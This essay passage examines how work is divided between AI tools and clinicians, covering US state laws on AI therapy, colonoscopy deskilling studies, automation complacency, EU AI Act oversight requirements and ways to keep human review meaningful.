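AI can also talk to someone directly, within limits, and pass the conversation to a human at set points. Mental health care is where lawmakers have argued most about this. Illinois passed one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. It sorts the work of therapy by how close AI comes to the client:

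- **Administrative support** includes scheduling, billing and messages about practical arrangements. A licensed therapist may use AI for these but remains responsible for what it produces.
- **Supplementary support** includes keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on progress and finding outside services. AI may help here too. If it records or transcribes a session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent.
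- **Therapeutic communication** means any exchange intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural problems. The therapist may not let AI conduct it with a client.

In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect a client's emotions, and must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

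Illinois allows AI to do the rest of a therapist's work but prohibits AI from talking to clients first and then handing them over to a human. The ban on detecting emotions goes further than this aim requires. It seems to rule out software that warns a therapist when a client sounds more hopeless than last week, even if only the therapist sees the warning.

Other states have set different limits. A 2025 Nevada law forbids companies from presenting AI as capable of providing mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000, but lets therapists use it for administrative work. A Utah law from the same year permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts advertising and the sale of users' health data. Laws on companion chatbots in New York, in force since November 2025, and California, in force since January 2026, require operators to have a procedure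 for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. These two laws come closest to requiring a handover, though a user referred to a helpline still has to make the call.

A handover works only if the software detects that one is needed. In the HAILEY trial, Sharma and colleagues tried to remove posts about self-harm by searching for particular words, but at least one post got through because its writer had put spaces between the letters of a word. Current models would easily recognize the spaced-out word, but a person in danger may write only that everyone would be better off without them, or not mention the danger.

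The main objection to Illinois's approach is that many people have no access to a therapist. Sharma and colleagues cite figures, now several years old, showing that most countries had fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. A ban on AI therapy may only send someone on a six-month waiting list to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy and that no clinician oversees.

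Defenders of Illinois's rule can reply that people who believe a chatbot is giving them therapy may stop looking for a therapist, and that a company may profit from keeping them talking. These are strong reasons to ban false claims and require working handovers, but weaker reasons to stop a licensed clinic from offering people on its waiting list a supervised chatbot with a nurse on call. The rule makes most sense for clients who already have a therapist, because they have been promised a person's attention and should get it.

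### Dividing up a cancer diagnosis

Suppose a doctor has to tell a woman that she has cancer and that it has spread. A clinic might divide the work like this:

| Part of the work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Collect the scans, test results and history | AI, and the doctor checks them |
| Estimate how each treatment would affect survival | AI and the doctor |
| Find out what she already knows and how much she wants to hear | The doctor |
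| Tell her the diagnosis | The doctor |
| Discuss what she wants from treatment | The doctor, who has read AI's estimates beforehand |
| Write the notes and a plain summary to take home | AI drafts, and the doctor corrects |
| Answer questions that night | AI, with a nurse taking over for new symptoms, signs of despair or questions about how long she has |

The division of work is less clear when the patient asks, "Will I be at my daughter's wedding in June?" Software may be able to answer the question about survival, estimating that people like her have a 60% chance of living until then. But she may also be asking for hope, or whether the family should hold the wedding earlier. The doctor might say, "I hope so, and I'll do all I can to get you there, but I wouldn't leave the important things until June."

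That sentence gives her an honest idea of the odds, some comfort and a piece of advice. AI can't supply the facts and leave the comfort to the doctor, because how the doctor states the facts is part of the comfort. The doctor also needs to understand the estimate well enough to know how much hope it allows. Zhao and colleagues had the same difficulty describing the emergency staff's work, and treated exploring a patient's goals and addressing the family's worries as one stage because the two happen together.

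Dividing the work by time is therefore better than separating facts from feelings. AI can help before and after the conversation, and the doctor can handle the whole conversation. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the researchers behind the meta-analyses described earlier, says that getting more from people and AI depends less on dividing subtasks than on redesigning the whole process. For the clinic, that could mean giving the doctor the summary the day before, booking a full hour and having the nurse who will be on call that night join the conversation.

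The night-time handover is the weakest part of the plan. If the woman asks the chatbot what "palliative" means in her summary, a correct definition may be how she learns that her doctors don't expect to cure her. The nurse should answer that question too, so the clinic has to predict which facts will be painful to learn.

### What is left for the staff

Handing the easy work to AI changes the job that remains. Suppose a cancer doctor sees 20 patients a day, and four of them get bad news. If AI takes over 12 of the 16 routine visits, half of the doctor's remaining eight patients get bad news. If the clinic then fills the 12 openings with the same mix of patients who still need a doctor, the doctor gives bad news to ten patients a day instead of four.

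That could be very hard to bear. One emergency physician told Zhao and colleagues that after losing his father to COVID he sometimes teared up in conversations he had once got through calmly. In the HAILEY trial, the empathy in people's replies tended to fall over a single session of ten posts. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) cites research linking sharing other people's emotions to more burnout, and understanding them and feeling compassion to less. These are correlations, and burnt-out staff may find compassion harder. But they suggest that hospitals that concentrate the distressing work should train people for it, rotate them and give them time to recover.

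Less paperwork has the opposite effect, since clinicians with AI scribes report less exhaustion. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger when AI takes over both the routine patients and the notes.

Routine visits also build the trust that doctors need in difficult ones. An emergency physician in the same interviews envied family doctors who have cared for a patient for ten years and earned that patient's trust. If AI handles the check-ups during those years, the family doctor will also be a stranger when the patient needs a doctor they know.

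The public would keep some of this work human whatever AI can do. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked Americans about 940 occupations. On average, people supported automating 30% of them with the AI available at the time, and 58% if AI could do the work better and more cheaply. For about 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, most objected on moral grounds even then. They object to AI holding the whole job. Someone who would never accept an AI priest may be happy for software to arrange the funeral, as long as the priest has time to sit with the family.

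## Whether the human's final say stays real

Suppose a radiologist signs every report but has not changed the software's answer once in the past year. The software may have become so good that there was nothing to change. Or the radiologist may have stopped looking closely, or learned that disagreeing causes trouble. The signed reports would look the same in each case, and the radiologist would still officially have the final say.

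### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), describes how operators of automated industrial plants end up in this position. Designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the plant for years may have become a beginner again. And when operators have to take over, the plant is usually behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual.

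Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator can't follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is a poor way to check the computer's work. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

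The more reliable an automated system is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice a problem and take over. The National Academies call this the "automation conundrum." For example, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with a program that is wrong on one scan in 20 will see two or three of its errors every day. If the program improves to one error in 1,000, the radiologist will see one about every 20 working days, after accepting roughly a thousand correct answers in a row.

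A supporting role for AI should offer some protection, because a radiologist who reads every scan is still practising, while Bainbridge's operators had stopped. But that protection is lost if the radiologist only glances at the software's mark and agrees with it, because they are then monitoring the software rather than practising.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software ran only on some dates, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared those colonoscopies with ones done before the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months or so before, and in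 22.4% of 648 patients examined without the software in the three months after.

The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the whole fall, about one in 17 patients examined without the software left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

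But nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study didn't record how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, though the rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

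Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. The heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

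Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) doubt that doctors really lost skill, because detection of advanced lesions did not fall. But advanced lesions tend to be larger and easier to see, so a doctor who had become less careful might miss small adenomas first.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, so a lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. Experiments outside medicine have found a similar effect within a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help solved more problems than others, but once the researchers took it away, they solved fewer and gave up more often. People don't forget how to solve problems in an hour, so they may well have become less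 willing to try.

### What later studies found

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

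The result for experienced doctors is precise enough to count against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. The Polish study estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, whereas the plausible range in Norway ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. But the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be real but temporary. AI also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it.

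The closest match to the Polish arrangement is a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Okumura and colleagues report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection without AI did not decline over three years, even though the doctors worked in rooms with and without AI. The doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

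The Japanese data raised a different worry, because doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. Henry and East point this out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) and suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 and 16, and argues that the cancers were so large, about 2 cm on average, that AI is unlikely to have affected whether doctors saw them. An unmeasured difference between the patients is probably the better explanation.

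Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors are unlikely to lose skills permanently within months, at least if they trained without AI. The studies don't cover doctors who never learned to work alone. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. US clinicians seem to share the concern. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

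Some lost skills may not matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once feared that younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until many complications no longer required open surgery. This is a good reason not to preserve every skill, but it doesn't apply to the skill of checking AI. Not knowing how to open an abdomen doesn't stop a surgeon from seeing that a patient is bleeding, but a radiologist who can't read a scan unaided can't tell when the software has missed a bleed, and so can't exercise a final say over it.

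### How a final say becomes a formality

A person can keep all their skill and still have no real say, because of how an organisation sets up the work. In *Automation complacency*, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", in which clinicians adopt the software's recommendation with little or no assessment of their own. A vendor may sell a product strictly as support, but a hospital under pressure to see more patients can turn it into a substitute without changing the software. Janhonen and colleagues count the result as substitution if nobody could examine the software's reasons in the time available, even when the product is labelled as support.

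The software's answer also changes the question the person asks. A nurse planning a patient's discharge would normally ask when the patient will be ready to go home. If the software has already proposed Thursday, the nurse is more likely to ask whether there is a good enough reason to choose another day. The answer may depend on information the software doesn't have, such as the stairs up to the patient's flat.

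Employers can make it hard for staff to overrule an algorithm. In 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. On a 20-day stay, that is a margin of less than five hours. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Even if the tool was only a guide, staff with that target would have little freedom to disagree with it.

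People misled by an AI may not realise it. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made when using AI were associated with its misleading advice. The clinicians denied in later interviews that it had misled them. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking its doctors to find out whether they still make the decisions.

### Seconds per case and overrides per thousand

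A program used by the American insurer Cigna, though not modern AI, shows how little a human decision can amount to. The program, PxDx, picked out claims whose treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the refusals. ProPublica's reporters Rucker, Miller and Armstrong found in 2023 that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the program was a simple sorting tool for low-cost claims and that patients had already received the treatment. That reduces the medical risk, but patients could still be left with a bill after a doctor had spent about a second on their claim.

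From 2014, a computer program in Poland scored unemployed people on their answers to a questionnaire and sorted them into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre clerks could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Reported reasons for not changing results included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The government later abandoned the system.

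A low override rate alone doesn't prove that people are rubber-stamping, but it does limit how many errors they can be catching:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / error rate

If the Polish program put 5% of people in the wrong group, the clerks corrected at most 0.58 / 5, or about 12%, of its errors. They could have corrected nearly all its errors only if it was wrong in fewer than six cases per thousand, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire.

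High override rates aren't reassuring either. The Kenyan clinical officers described earlier clearly had a real final say, but experts thought they often used it badly. To judge a reviewer, a hospital needs to know how often they override the software when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

### What Article 14 asks

The European Union's AI Act turns the final say into a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides who gets public benefits or sorts emergency patients. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

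- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

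The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but businesses complained that the necessary standards and guidelines weren't ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that decide on benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The 2024 Act put most diagnostic software in the second group because such software counts as a medical device.

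Article 14 describes a capable overseer quite well, but it mostly covers what the overseer must be *able* to do. It sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody oversees a system "effectively" in 1.2 seconds, but would have to win that argument case by case. Requiring overseers to stay aware of over-reliance also seems a weak protection when clinicians misled by AI deny that it misled them.

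### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made two criticisms. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. An official who would otherwise reject a faulty benefits algorithm may approve it because a caseworker will check each decision. When the checks fail, the caseworker becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

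The obvious reply is that every safeguard fails if nobody maintains it. A hospital tests its smoke alarms and replaces the ones that don't work, rather than giving up on alarms. Managers could likewise measure how many errors reviewers catch, hire enough reviewers and give them enough time.

This reply is right within limits, but much of it agrees with Green, who also wants evidence. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before approval. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing. Defenders of oversight tend to let the system run, whereas Green would make the agency wait. Waiting is the better rule where a wrong decision can take away someone's income or harm their health and the existing service works tolerably well, but it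 is harder to defend where people currently get no service.

Testing also can't address Green's concern about systems with a bad purpose. If a government decides that the unemployed people with the poorest prospects should get the least help, a perfectly attentive clerk will only apply that policy more accurately.

### Which protections work

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to introduce safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgment. The oldest idea is regular unaided work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In research reviewed by the National Academies, periods of manual control improved people's engagement, performance and skill retention. Most of that research used simulated control tasks, though, and the evidence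 from colonoscopy conflicts. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI on many days, while the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI and their unaided detection did not fall.

Patients can get worse care when clinicians work without AI that would have helped. A radiologist can avoid this by practicing without AI on old scans whose outcomes are known. Doing this every few months would let the hospital measure the radiologist's unaided skill and notice any decline before the software fails.

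Planted errors test attention directly. Airports do something similar because people miss rare things: they insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The team later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. This is good evidence for planting errors, but it comes from people searching images, not from doctors reviewing an AI's conclusions.

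Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A hospital can reduce that risk by telling reviewers about each planted error as soon as they have dealt with it, which it must do anyway to keep the error from reaching a patient. It also needs to plant enough errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

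Nobody can review a claim properly in a second, so reviewers need some limit on their caseload. There is a legal precedent for this. US federal rules allow a laboratory technician to examine at most 100 cervical screening slides in 24 hours, and require the laboratory to recheck at least a tenth of those judged normal. But there is little direct evidence on what limit would keep people alert when they review AI, and a bored reviewer with plenty of time may still miss errors. A hospital could find its own limit by planting errors at different workloads and seeing when reviewers start to catch fewer of them.

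Authority to stop using the system has the least evidence behind it, perhaps because few organisations have tested it. It matters most when many small errors suggest a fault in the software, because overriding one case at a time won't fix that. People use this authority when they know how to work without the machine. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless a manager was there to prevent it. Doctors may be less willing. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," Eric Poon, a health information officer at Duke Health, said in Tanner's report. The authority is of little use to staff who dread working without the system, so this protection depends on regular unaided practice.

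All this takes time, and the hospital probably bought the software to save time. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. If a hospital won't pay for that training, or if its reviewers still miss most planted errors after training and with lighter caseloads, it has in practice delegated the decision to the software. It should then either withdraw the software or openly acknowledge the delegation and make someone senior answerable for the error rate, as the head of a laboratory is for an automated blood test.
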